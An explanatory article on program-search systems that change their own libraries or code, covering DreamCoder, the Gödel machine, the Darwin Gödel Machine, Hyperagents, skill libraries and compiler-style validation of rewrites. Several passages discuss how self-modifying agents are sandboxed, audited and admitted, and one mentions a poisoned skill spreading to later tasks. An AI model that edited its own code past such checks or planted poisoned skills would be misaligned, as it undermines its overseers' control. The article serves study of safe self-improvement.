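# Self-modifying libraries and self-rewriting agents in program search

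## Programs that change their own building blocks and their own code

Program search is an artificial intelligence method in which a computer solves a task by generating candidate programs and testing them, instead of computing the answer directly in a neural network. Some program-search systems also change themselves as they work. They add new functions to the library from which they build programs, or they edit their own code, and the edited version then works on the next task and sometimes writes the next edit. Such a change is usually called self-modification if it lasts and affects what the system does later.

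The idea of programs that modify themselves predates today's language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that extends its own programming language while it solves small puzzles. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a coding agent edit its own Python code, using benchmark results instead of proof as the evidence for a change. A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also allows edits to the part of the program that writes the edits. Anyone who runs such a system has to decide which changes to keep, and on what grounds.

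### Searching for a program

Suppose the task is to find a function that turns 1 into 4, 2 into 6 and 5 into 12. The system starts with a library (its stock of named functions) containing `increment`, which adds one, `double`, which multiplies by two, and `square`, which multiplies a number by itself. A program is a chain of these functions.

No single function turns 1 into 4, as the first pair requires, but four of the nine chains of two functions do: increment then double, increment then square, double then double, and double then square. The second pair requires 6, and the last three chains give 9, 8 and 16. Increment then double gives 6 and also turns 5 into 12, so the search stops there.

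The search uses only the three pairs, so its result is uncertain. A longer program could match all three and still give a different output for 6. The same function can also be written in other ways, such as "double, increment, increment", which is longer but gives the same output for every number.

The number of candidates in this method grows exponentially with the length of the chain, which makes the search difficult. With $b$ functions to choose from at each step, there are $b^d$ chains of length $d$. Three functions give 9 chains of length two, 59,049 of length ten and about 3.5 billion of length twenty. Twenty functions give about ten trillion chains of length ten. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of DreamCoder's search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is program size and breadth is the number of functions with a high probability at each choice.

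A better library reduces the exponent in the search time by making the target program shorter. DreamCoder found a program to sort a list of numbers in under ten minutes, using five function calls. Written with only the system's initial functions, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find it. The comparison somewhat favors the library, because the ten minutes came after six rounds of learning on 109 tasks and a trained neural network guided the search. Brute-force search would still be infeasible after any plausible correction for these advantages.

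The functions that a system adds to its own library are called abstractions, and they can make search slower as well as faster. Suppose the toy system stores "increment, then double" as a fourth function. A task that needs this step three times in a row used to require a chain of six functions, one of 729 possible chains. Now it requires a chain of three, one of 64. But a six-step task that can't use the new function becomes harder, because there are now 4,096 chains to try instead of 729. A system that extends its library therefore needs some way to test whether an addition speeds up search overall.

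Recent systems have a large language model write the candidates, which is far better than trying chains blindly. They still generate a program, test it, and keep or discard it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that program is the agent itself.

### Library, scaffold and weights

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey, describe an agent at time $t$ as a pair,

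$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t).$$

$\theta_t$ is the weights of the language model, the numbers that training adjusts. $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, the ordinary code and text around the model that make it an agent. Many engineers call this the "harness". It consists of prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$, such as rules for when to retry. The contents of a single conversation are part of neither the weights nor the scaffold. They steer the agent during a task, but the system normally discards them afterwards, and Ren and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for changes that persist.

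A DreamCoder-style library is a set of functions in a small formal language and involves no language model. The closest equivalent in a language-model agent is its set of tools and stored routines, which is part of the scaffold, so the boundary between library and scaffold is blurred in practice. The boundary between scaffold and weights is much clearer, though some systems deliberately cross it. In *RSIFlow* (2026), one agent directs updates to another agent's weights, its harness and the work it produces, while the directing agent's own weights stay fixed and only its harness evolves.

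The focus here is on libraries and scaffolds, with weights discussed mainly for contrast. A change to a library or scaffold is a change to text, which a person can read, compare with the earlier version and undo. A weight update changes a great many numbers at once, with no description of what each one does. Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, which are more stable. Zhang and colleagues left retraining models to future work because of the computation it takes.

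The effect of a code change can be hard to predict even when the code is readable, however, because it also depends on the language model's weights. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their main experiment, which had used one language model, and ran it with others. On 200 software-repair tasks, the evolved scaffold raised the success rate by 10 points with OpenAI's o3-mini (from 23.0% to 33.0%) and by 40.5 points with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (from 19.0% to 59.5%).

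### Evaluators, diffs and audits

An evaluator is the code, tests and scoring rule that determine whether a change stays. In the toy example, it is the three number pairs and the requirement to match all of them. For a coding agent, it is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automated tests.

A diff is the line-by-line record of what a change removed and added, and programmers have used diffs for decades to review each other's work. In this one, from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

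```
- "enum": ["view", "create", "edit"],
+ "enum": ["view", "create", "str_replace"],
```

The agent has taken the command `edit` off the list of things its file tool can do and put `str_replace` in its place.

In an audit, someone other than the system that made such changes examines what each change did and whether it should have been accepted. The auditor needs the lineage, which is the recorded chain of changes from the first version to the current one. Zhang and colleagues kept a full record of code changes and test results so that they could analyse a run afterwards and roll it back.

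### Four claims about one rewritten tool

The diff above comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for handling files. The file tool could only show a whole file, and its `edit` command could only overwrite a whole file, so changing one line meant supplying all the others again. The system rewrote this tool twice on the way to its best agent. The first rewrite added an optional `view_range`, which shows only the requested lines. The second replaced `edit` with `str_replace`, which swaps one passage for another if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error.

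The first change plausibly leaves the tool's existing behavior intact, since a call without a line range should still return the whole file. The diff almost confirms this. For such a call, the new code uses the old file-reading function, then passes the text to a helper that adds line numbers. It gives the helper a starting number of 1, where the old code gave none. The two versions agree only if the helper already started at 1 by default, and the helper is outside the changed lines. The tests the agent wrote for this change cover the new line ranges and their error messages, but none of them tries a call without a range.

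A proof that the old and new code agree on every input, as "double, increment, increment" agrees with "increment, double", would fully support this claim. Tests support it partially. The claim also depends on whether "the tool" includes its description, which the same diff changed. That description is sent to the language model, so the model may start making different calls even if every old call returns the same text. The claim is false for the second change, since a call to `edit` now fails.

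A different claim is that the new tool stays **within a stated safety rule**, for example that it never writes to a file outside the project it is working on. A formal version of such a rule is a specification. Behaviour may now change freely as long as no run breaks the rule, and since a test run covers only itself, the claim calls for a proof about all runs or for a mechanism that blocks violations as they happen. The diff offers little help here. According to its own documentation, the tool's path check covers whether a path exists and whether it leads to a file, with nothing about where the file lies. Zhang and colleagues relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment around the whole agent. That was sensible, because the agent's other tool runs shell commands, and a shell command can write to a file just as well. A rule for the file tool alone would have constrained very little.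 (It would also have been satisfied by a file tool that never writes anything.)

The most ambitious claim is that the change is **provably useful**. This requires a utility function, which formally states what the system should maximise, and a theorem. Schmidhuber requires the theorem to show that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. For the file tool, the proof would have to start from axioms about the computer, the tasks to come, and how a particular language model will respond to a new tool description. The last seems to be the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, and point out that a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine that requires proof must also pass up every improvement it cannot prove. The theorem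 covers only what the utility function measures, so a provably useful rewrite may still make stray writes to other people's files if the function ignores them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each version of an agent on a set of tasks and counts the successes, so its evidence for a change is that the new version scored better than its predecessor. This evidence has a large advantage over reasoning about the code because it comes from running the language model with the new tool. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same idea, finer-grained editing, could perform very differently, which seems hard to predict from the diffs. But a score covers only the tasks in the set, and language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so part of any difference in scores may be luck.

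A better score also doesn't change the safety rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes this principle in its formal description of a self-changing agent. One mechanism proposes candidate updates, a policy selects among them, and a further step commits the choice. The policy takes two separate inputs, an estimate of usefulness and a condition for authorisation. Under the heading "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", the paper argues that an update's local success shows it is useful but doesn't give permission to reuse it more widely. The paper adds that usefulness and safety need not conflict, but a selection process that measures only usefulness will not detect when they do.

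### Four systems side by side

DreamCoder, the Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents differ in how much they allow to change, but each keeps something fixed. Zhang and colleagues observe in *Hyperagents* that this is true of every implemented system, if only because its hardware, execution environment and objective stay fixed. Their system combines a task agent, which solves tasks, with a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

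The last column of the table needs careful reading, because the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents add any new version that works at all to an archive of earlier versions, even if it does not beat its parent. A version's score then affects how likely the system is to build on it. DreamCoder also uses a score, but that score measures how much a new function shortens the programs already found.

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | What admits a change |
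|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, from Ellis and colleagues | Its library, and the neural network that guides its search | The learning procedure and the training tasks | The new function lowers the combined length of the library and of the programs found so far, rewritten to use it |
| Gödel machine, from Schmidhuber | Any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs | The rules by which the hardware operates | A proof, from the axioms, that rewriting now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone |
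| Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang and colleagues | The agent's own Python code, including prompts, tools and workflow | The language models, the benchmark, the upkeep of the archive and the choice of parents | The new version compiles and can still edit code; its benchmark score affects how often it becomes a parent |
| Hyperagents, from Zhang and colleagues | The code of both the task agent and the meta agent | The evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and, outside one preliminary experiment, the choice of parents | The new version compiles; its score affects how often it becomes a parent |

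## How program-search systems grow a library of abstractions

Of the four systems in the table, DreamCoder makes the most modest kind of change, since it mostly adds functions to a library. It repeats three phases, which Ellis and colleagues call waking, abstraction and dreaming. It solves tasks with its current library, looks for shared code in the solutions, and then trains the neural network that guides its search.

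### One cycle of DreamCoder

In the wake phase, the system searches for programs that solve the tasks in a training batch. The neural network estimates from a task's examples which library functions a solution is likely to contain, and the system tries candidate programs starting with the most probable. Several programs often fit the same examples, so the system keeps up to five per task, favoring those that are short in the current language.

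The abstraction phase looks for code that these programs have in common, which is harder than it sounds because shared code is often hidden. Suppose the wake phase found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The starting language has no function for "do this to each element", so each program contains its own loop:

```
double_all(list)   = if empty: []  else: [first + first] then double_all(rest)
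subtract_all(list) = if empty: []  else: [first - 1]     then subtract_all(rest)
```

The two programs use the same loop, but each applies a different operation inside it. DreamCoder therefore refactors the programs, which means rewriting them into other forms that should compute the same results (checking that they do is a separate problem). In one of these forms, the operation becomes an argument. The remaining code is now identical in both programs, so DreamCoder can store it as a function, which programmers know as `map`.

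Even this small example has about $10^{14}$ possible refactorings. DreamCoder limits how far a rewrite may depart from the original and stores the alternatives in a graph where they share common parts. Ellis and colleagues report that a graph with a million nodes, computed in minutes, can represent all $10^{14}$ refactorings, which would take centuries to list one by one.

DreamCoder's neural network needs more training data than the 100 to 200 training tasks can provide. In the dreaming phase, the system assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new tasks, solves those tasks, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from these invented tasks and half from real tasks the system has already solved. A better library also produces better invented tasks. When the system was learning to draw, its early dreams were mostly simple line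 segments, but after twenty cycles they combined learned shapes into complex pictures.

### What a new function costs

The abstraction phase chooses the library $L$ that minimises

$$-\log P[L] \;+\; \sum_{x} \min_{\rho}\big(-\log P[x \mid \rho]\,P[\rho \mid L]\big),$$

where $x$ runs over the solved tasks and $\rho$ over the refactorings of the programs found for each task. A negative log-probability can be read as a length, because an efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things. The first term is then the length of the library, and the second is the total length of the programs when written with that library. The factor $P[x \mid \rho]$ checks that a program still solves its task. For tasks given as input-output pairs, it equals 1 if the program fits and 0 if it doesn't.

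An abstraction saves more symbols the more often it is used. Suppose ten programs each contain the same six-symbol expression, for a total of 60 symbols. Turning the expression into a named abstraction takes 6 symbols for the definition and 10 for the ten uses of its name, which saves 44. With two uses, the total falls from 12 to 8, a saving of 4. With one use, it rises from 6 to 7. In general, abstracting an expression of $s$ symbols with $n$ uses saves $ns-(s+n)$ symbols.

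Most useful functions take arguments, and every call has to supply them, which reduces the saving. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, a preprint that applies DreamCoder's cycle to descriptions of everyday events, writes the saving as

$$n\,c_{\text{old}} - (c_{\text{lib}} + n\,c_{\text{new}}),$$

with $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ as the cost per use before and after, and $c_{\text{lib}}$ as the cost of the definition. For "John gave Mary the book", a general operator for transferring any property costs 5 units per use, because each use must specify the property. A specialised operator for transferring possession costs 4 units per use and 5 to define, so it takes five uses to pay for itself. Balogh's system also removes any operator that later fails to repay its definition in actual use. This seems a sensible precaution, since a pattern can be common in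 past programs and still be of little use to the next search.

Symbol counting also doesn't reflect that, in the toy example, adding a fourth function made tasks that couldn't use it harder. Choosing among three equally likely functions takes about 1.58 bits and choosing among four takes 2, so every program that doesn't use the new function becomes about 26% longer in bits.

### What DreamCoder learned

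Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, and text editing offers the clearest comparison with other systems. DreamCoder trained on 128 generated tasks and then attempted 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after. With an hour and eight processors per problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3% and the competition's best entrant solved 82.4%. DreamCoder used a single learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a different hand-written library for each one.

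In two experiments, the system built its library from a small set of starting functions. In the first, it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities in eight cycles, starting with numerical data for them, arithmetic and some basic list functions. It first built vector operations such as the inner product, and then a general inverse-square form that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. In the second, it started from a small part of the 1959 version of Lisp and rediscovered `map` and other standard list functions. This experiment used 20 introductory programming exercises and took about a year of total processor time, so Ellis and colleagues recommend starting with a richer language whenever one is available.

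Ellis and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. In drawing and in building towers of toy blocks, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The most informative comparison was with a version that stored each complete solution as a new function, without looking for shared parts. The full system solved more tasks than this version, which suggests that compression contributes something beyond storing old solutions. They also found that the number of solved tasks correlated with the depth of the library (0.79), where deeper libraries are those in which functions call other learned functions. This is weaker evidence, because both depth and success tend to rise as training continues.

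Ellis and colleagues also claim that the learned libraries are "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". Their evidence is mostly their own reading of the code. In the drawing library they found functions for polygons, circles and spirals. In the list library they traced how a filtering function led to one for the maximum, then to one for the $n$th largest element, then to a sorting program. These examples give the claim some support, but the readers were experts who already knew what a polygon function looks like. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, a later system with some of the same authors, say that DreamCoder's libraries are "not necessarily interpretable". Reading them takes knowledge of the domain and of lambda calculus, the notation DreamCoder uses for its programs.

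### Faster ways to find shared code

DreamCoder's refactoring step doesn't scale well, because the number of possible rewrites grows very quickly as programs get longer. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a tool that mostly avoids rewriting by building candidate abstractions directly and checking where they match the existing programs.

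Stitch starts with an almost blank pattern and gradually fills it in, for example by refining "3 plus something" to "3 plus the product of two things". Each step makes the pattern more specific, so it can match only where the previous version did. Stitch can therefore calculate an upper limit on the compression that any completion of a pattern could achieve. If that limit is below the compression from the best abstraction found so far, Stitch discards the pattern and all its completions. Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's algorithm and used about 100 times less memory, while producing libraries of comparable quality.

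Comparing code as written can miss shared patterns, though. For example, "2 + 1" and "1 + 3" are both "something plus one", but the symbols come in a different order. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user supply equations for a domain, such as $X + Y = Y + X$, and then searches for shared patterns across all the equivalent ways of writing each program.

A library can depend on accidents of how earlier solutions were written. In an example from Cao and colleagues, three drawing programs had a combined size of 208 units, and a single function for scaled polygons reduced them to 72, including the function itself. Some of the programs contained a pointless step that scaled a shape by a factor of one. Removing that step shortened the original programs to 196 units, but a method that uses only the programs' written form then found a worse function and ended at 81. With the equation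 "any figure equals itself scaled by one", babble recovered the better function and the total of 72.

### Adding a language model

LILO keeps DreamCoder's basic loop and its kind of systematic search, but also has a language model write many of the candidate programs. It finds abstractions with Stitch, which is fast enough for LILO to rebuild its whole library from the starting functions in every round, so it can drop early mistakes.

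The language model had trouble with Stitch's abstractions at first, because they had names like `fn_42`. On text-editing tasks, it solved 76.1% on average without a library, but only 53.2% when Grand and colleagues gave it the functions under these names. They then had a language model write a readable name and description for each function, so `fn_42`, which matches any vowel, became `vowel_regex`. The average rose to 62.9%, still well below the result without a library.

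The complete LILO system, with systematic search added, did best in all three domains that Grand and colleagues tested. It solved 77.1% of text-editing tasks, against 43.9% for a version of DreamCoder that also used task descriptions. Much of this advantage seems to come from the language model and the search rather than the library, since a language model with the same kind of search but no library learning solved 76.6%. LILO's lead over that system was also below one percentage point on questions about simple scenes. It was 11 points in drawing, but LILO's results there varied widely over only three runs.

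The learned libraries helped much more when systematic search ran on its own. With the original text-editing functions, the search solved 22.0% of the test tasks. DreamCoder's library raised this to 41.6% and LILO's to 64.3%. A stored function saves a blind search many steps, while a language model may already be able to write the same code from its training.

Some of the generated descriptions were also wrong. One function in LILO's library draws polygons with sides of constant length, but according to its description, the length doubles. This error would mislead a person reading the library and could mislead a language model that relies on the description.

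### Agents that store skills

Language-model agents soon began to keep libraries of ordinary code. The best-known early example is Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for its tasks. Voyager stored the ones that worked and retrieved them later by comparing their descriptions with the new task. It has no equivalent of DreamCoder's compression test. Grand and colleagues note that systems of this kind have difficulty selecting what to keep and rely on many ad hoc rules.

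An entry in such a library is now usually called a "skill", and the approach is common enough to have a survey of changing skill libraries, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026). *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) defines a skill as a description, instructions for carrying it out, and optionally an external tool. Under this definition, the agent chooses a skill from the descriptions alone, so an inaccurate description can send it to the wrong skill even if the code works. A poisoned skill could affect every later task that calls it.

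### Libraries that nobody reuses

The obvious test of a library is whether the system reuses its entries. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked this for two language-model systems reported to improve results in mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, collects lemmas, small proved statements meant to help with later proofs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were among the inputs to the final step of a successful proof, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

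TroVE writes Python functions to solve word problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it, its final libraries contained only 15 functions, excluding import statements, and it successfully reused a library function only three times in 3,201 test questions. When they disabled its use of the library and kept the number of attempts per question the same, its accuracy on number theory problems rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

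Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to both systems giving the language model more chances. TroVE generates 15 answers and takes a majority vote, while LEGO-Prover retries failed steps. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem without any sharing between problems, although that test covered just 12 problems and two runs. The researchers suspect that the mathematics problems given to TroVE were too varied for a shared library to help, since Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the problems have in common.

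A lemma could still help as a model to imitate, even if no proof copies it exactly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the finished proofs. LEGO-Prover's proofs did reuse text from the lemmas it retrieved. But those lemmas were no more likely than others to show up in two different proofs, so each one seems to have helped with at most one problem.

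The same paper also controlled for computation. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3%, while a simpler method with the same number of attempts and no library solved 23.1%. However, each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8% and the simpler method 23.1%, a difference well within the noise. To test whether the library needed more time to become useful, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave the simpler method enough extra attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full computation. The simpler method still did about as well or better.

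These results concern two systems and models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they don't rule out that language models can benefit from a library, but they do show that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the library caused it. A proof checker had verified that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were correct, but it couldn't test whether they would be needed again. DreamCoder's compression test would have rejected nearly all of them, because defining a function that is used only once adds more code than it saves.

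### Finding the right skill in a large library

Even a library of useful skills can become hard to use as it grows. Li built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the right one for each task. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills, began falling at about 30, and reached roughly 20% at 200. Li calls this a "phase transition", but the fitted curve is smooth, and Li describes a steady decline in the results section.

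Similarity between skills explains much of the problem. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose the right skill every time. When Li replaced half of them with close competitors, such as "compute the average" alongside "calculate the sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. This is worrying for systems that write their own skills, because an agent that repeatedly faces similar tasks may well write many near-duplicates. Li's early results suggest that it helps to choose a category first and then a skill within it.

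*Skill-Use* (2026) reports a different pattern in agents that were free to use no skill. The experiment placed the right skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with random skills as distractors. Performance fell between 1 and 10 skills and then changed little. The agents rarely picked a wrong skill, and most failures came from not using any. Li's models were told to answer with a skill, so they couldn't fail in that way. Both results may be right, since the decline Li found becomes severe only in libraries of many more than 30 skills.

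Better retrieval can let a library grow larger before accuracy drops. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes one method that follows the dependencies between skills and maintains performance in libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills while using less text. It also cites a benchmark with 26,000 skills on which better retrieval helped, but agents still had trouble deciding whether they needed a skill and using it. There is probably no single library size that is safe for every agent, since the point where accuracy drops depends, according to the survey, on the retriever, the length of the descriptions and the overlap between skills.

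### How one new entry changes the next search

Adding a function to a library doesn't change the code or outputs of existing programs. But the next search can use the new function, so it may find a different program for the same task.

The toy library of `increment`, `double` and `square` illustrates this. Suppose the only example is that 2 should become 6, and the system takes the shortest program that fits. With the original library, that program is "increment, then double", which turns 3 into 8. Now suppose other tasks have led the system to store "square, increment, increment" as a single function. This function also turns 2 into 6, and it counts as one step, so the search finds it first. The answer for 3 changes from 8 to 11.

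DreamCoder reduces this risk by giving several examples for most tasks and keeping up to five programs per task. But a function added early can still influence many later additions. It appears in the random programs of the dreaming phase, which are used to train the network that guides the next search. The next round of abstraction then draws on the programs found in that search.

A similar effect appeared in LILO, where adding anonymous functions made the language model worse at new tasks, and in the *Skill-Use* experiment, where unrelated skills made agents less likely to use the right one. Checking that every old program still behaves as before would not reveal these effects. To find them, an auditor has to rerun the search with and without the new entry, on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

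## Checking that a rewrite leaves behaviour unchanged

Changing a library can also break working programs if the system rewrites them to use a new function, as DreamCoder does. Compilers have the same problem because they usually rewrite a program to make it faster while translating it into instructions for a processor. Compiler developers have therefore long needed ways to check whether the result still does what the original did, and most methods for checking rewritten code come from their work.

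### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One option is to prove once that a compiler is correct for every program it accepts. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, did this for CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. He wrote most of it in Coq, a system for writing programs together with proofs that a computer checks. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of the lines, and the correctness proof makes up 76%.

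A proof that a compiler is correct covers only one version of it. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) argue that this discourages further improvement, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. They propose checking each of the compiler's outputs against its source program instead of proving the compiler itself correct. If the two programs correspond, their tool produces a proof that a very simple checker can confirm. If not, it produces a counterexample, a case where the two programs behave differently.

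Checking each rewrite seems to suit self-modifying systems better than proving once that the rewriter is correct. The rewriter may itself change, and in recent systems it is a language model, which nobody knows how to prove correct.

CompCert combines the two approaches. It uses an unproved algorithm to decide which variables can share a processor register, then runs a proved checker on the result. Checking is easier than allocating, since the checker mainly has to confirm that no two variables share a register while both are still needed. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, because the validator rejects all incorrect output. It may also reject some correct output.

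### How a validator compares two programs

A validator needs a formal semantics for both programs, which defines mathematically what each instruction does. It also needs a relation between their states, which specifies how the variables of one program correspond to those of the other at matching points.

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, works through an example that looks like this in simplified form. The original loop does a multiplication on every pass, and the optimised loop replaces it with a running total:

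```
original:   write g*i + 3;  i = i + 1               (i starts at 0)
optimised:  write r;  r = r + g;  i = i + 1         (i starts at 0, r at 3)
```

The relation is that `i` and `g` have the same values in both loops and that $r = g \cdot i + 3$ at the start of each pass. It holds on the first pass because $g \cdot 0 + 3 = 3$. We must also show that if it holds at the start of one pass, it holds at the start of the next. Each pass changes $r$ to $r + g$ and $i$ to $i + 1$, so we need $r + g = g(i+1) + 3$, which follows from adding $g$ to both sides of the original equation. Both loops therefore write the same values however long they run, provided they also stop after the same pass.

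The proof also assumes that writing the results to memory never overwrites `g`. Necula notes that this could be false, since C doesn't check whether a program writes past the end of an array. His validator assumes it anyway because compilers do.

An automatic solver checks obligations like these, typically by searching for values that violate them. It may prove that no such values exist, which shows that the rewrite is valid, or it may find a counterexample. It may also run out of time. Better solvers can't entirely prevent this, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

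Necula tested his validator on GCC, a widely used C compiler, while GCC compiled its own code. The validator worked out the relation itself by comparing the program before and after each stage. It failed to resolve 0.01% of its constraints for the stage that reorders instructions and 3.5% for the stage that removes repeated calculations. Each failure raises an alarm that a person has to investigate. For some optimisations, about 10% of the compiled functions had a false alarm.

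### A rewrite that looks safe

Replacing `x*2/2` with `x` is correct for mathematical integers, but it can change the result for signed 8-bit integers in wrapping arithmetic. These integers can only hold values from −128 to 127, and a result outside this range wraps around to the other end. For x = 100, doubling gives 200, which wraps to 200 − 256 = −56, and halving that gives −28, whereas the simplified program returns 100.

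The two versions agree for every x from −64 to 63, which is half of the 256 possible inputs. The rewrite would pass a test suite that tried only small numbers, but a solver that searched all 256 inputs would quickly find a counterexample. The validator could still accept the rewrite with a precondition if the surrounding program guarantees that x stays between −64 and 63.

Whether the rewrite is correct also depends on the language. Python's integers have no fixed size, so the same rewrite (with Python's integer division, `//`) is correct there for every integer, but it is wrong for 0.5, which the original code turns into 0. A validator for Python would need to account for which types of value can reach this line.

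### Refinement instead of equality

In some languages, arithmetic that overflows has no defined result. Replacing `x*2/2` with `x` is then acceptable even when `x*2` overflows, because the original program had no defined result for that input. The reverse replacement is not acceptable, because it makes a defined result undefined, but a test for equality would reject both replacements.

Validators for such languages therefore check refinement. A new program refines an old one if everything the new program can do on a given input is something the old program was allowed to do. Leroy writes this as

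$$S \text{ safe} \implies \forall B\,\big(C \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B\big),$$

where $S$ is the source program, $C$ is the compiled program, and $C \Downarrow B$ means that $C$ can run with observable behaviour $B$. The source is safe if it never performs an undefined operation.

Leroy considers strict equality "too strong to be usable" for compilers. For example, C allows several orders for evaluating an expression and the compiler picks one, so the compiled program has fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division whose result nobody uses, which removes a possible divide-by-zero crash. As Lopes and Regehr write in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change the meaning of code, "but in allowed ways". Refinement, which permits such changes, is the same as equality if the source program has only one possible behaviour on each input and no undefined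 operations.

### Alive2 and the limits of automatic checking

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator for LLVM, a compiler that many programming languages share. The validator translates a function into logical formulas before and after an optimisation, then uses the Z3 solver to search for an input on which refinement fails, meaning that the optimised version does something the original does not allow.

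Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and detected 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail in this setting. They reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 of them by the time of publication. The unit tests had seldom failed, because they mostly compare the optimised code with the text that a developer expected.

In one of the bugs, LLVM reordered the sum $((a+b)+c)+d$ as $(a+c)+(b+d)$ in 8-bit arithmetic where overflow is undefined. With the values 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original sum never overflows, but the new one overflows when it adds 100 and 100.

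Alive2 writes out a fixed number of passes through each loop and checks only the runs that finish within that number, so it misses errors that appear later. Lopes and colleagues accepted some missed bugs in order to avoid false alarms and keep the tool fully automatic. They tested it on 36 known bugs that other people had reported, and it found 29. It missed five because of a simplifying assumption about memory, one because it involved an infinite loop, and one because it needed about 65,000 passes through a loop.

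Coverage was much lower on a full application. When LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, its optimisations produced about 12,200 pairs of functions that differed. Alive2 validated 2,314 of them (19%) and found 38 violations. It timed out on 2,102 pairs, and 7,543 used features it didn't support. More time would probably not have helped much, because raising the solver's limit from one minute to five increased the number of validated pairs across five applications by less than 5%.

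These trade-offs make sense for a tool that reports bugs to busy developers. But in a system that accepts its own rewrites automatically, a missed error is likely to do more harm than a rejected improvement. Such a system should treat a timeout as a rejection, which is also Leroy's rule for validators. It should also treat a bounded check of a loop as a thorough test rather than a proof, since the check doesn't cover longer runs.

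A verdict also depends on the validator's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check to be valid. For Alive2, this includes Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could produce wrong answers. It also includes the formal semantics of LLVM's internal language, which was specified only in informal English. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible meanings for one instruction, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones.

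### Expanding a new function back into old programs

A refactored library is often easier to check than optimised machine code, because the checker can undo the refactoring. In the earlier example, DreamCoder found the loop shared by `double_all` and `subtract_all` and stored it as `map`:

```
map(f, list)     = if empty: []  else: [f(first)] then map(f, rest)
double_all(list) = map(n -> n + n, list)
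```

To check the new `double_all`, replace the call to `map` with its definition and put the doubling operation in place of `f`:

```
double_all(list) = if empty: []  else: [first + first] then map(n -> n + n, rest)
```

The last call is `double_all(rest)` by the new definition, so this is the original program. Both versions follow the same rule at every step, so induction on the length of the list shows that they return the same result for every finite list. The checker then repeats this check for `subtract_all` and every other program the refactoring changed. If a new function calls other learned functions, the checker expands those too.

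For a function without a loop, such as "increment, then double" in the toy library, expansion restores the old chain, so comparing the text is enough. The check is harder if the refactoring tool also used equations, as babble does with $X + Y = Y + X$. The expanded program may then look different from the original, and the checker has to confirm that each equation is true in the language being used. A tool's equations could easily include "x\*2/2 = x", which is false for fixed-width integers when x\*2 overflows.

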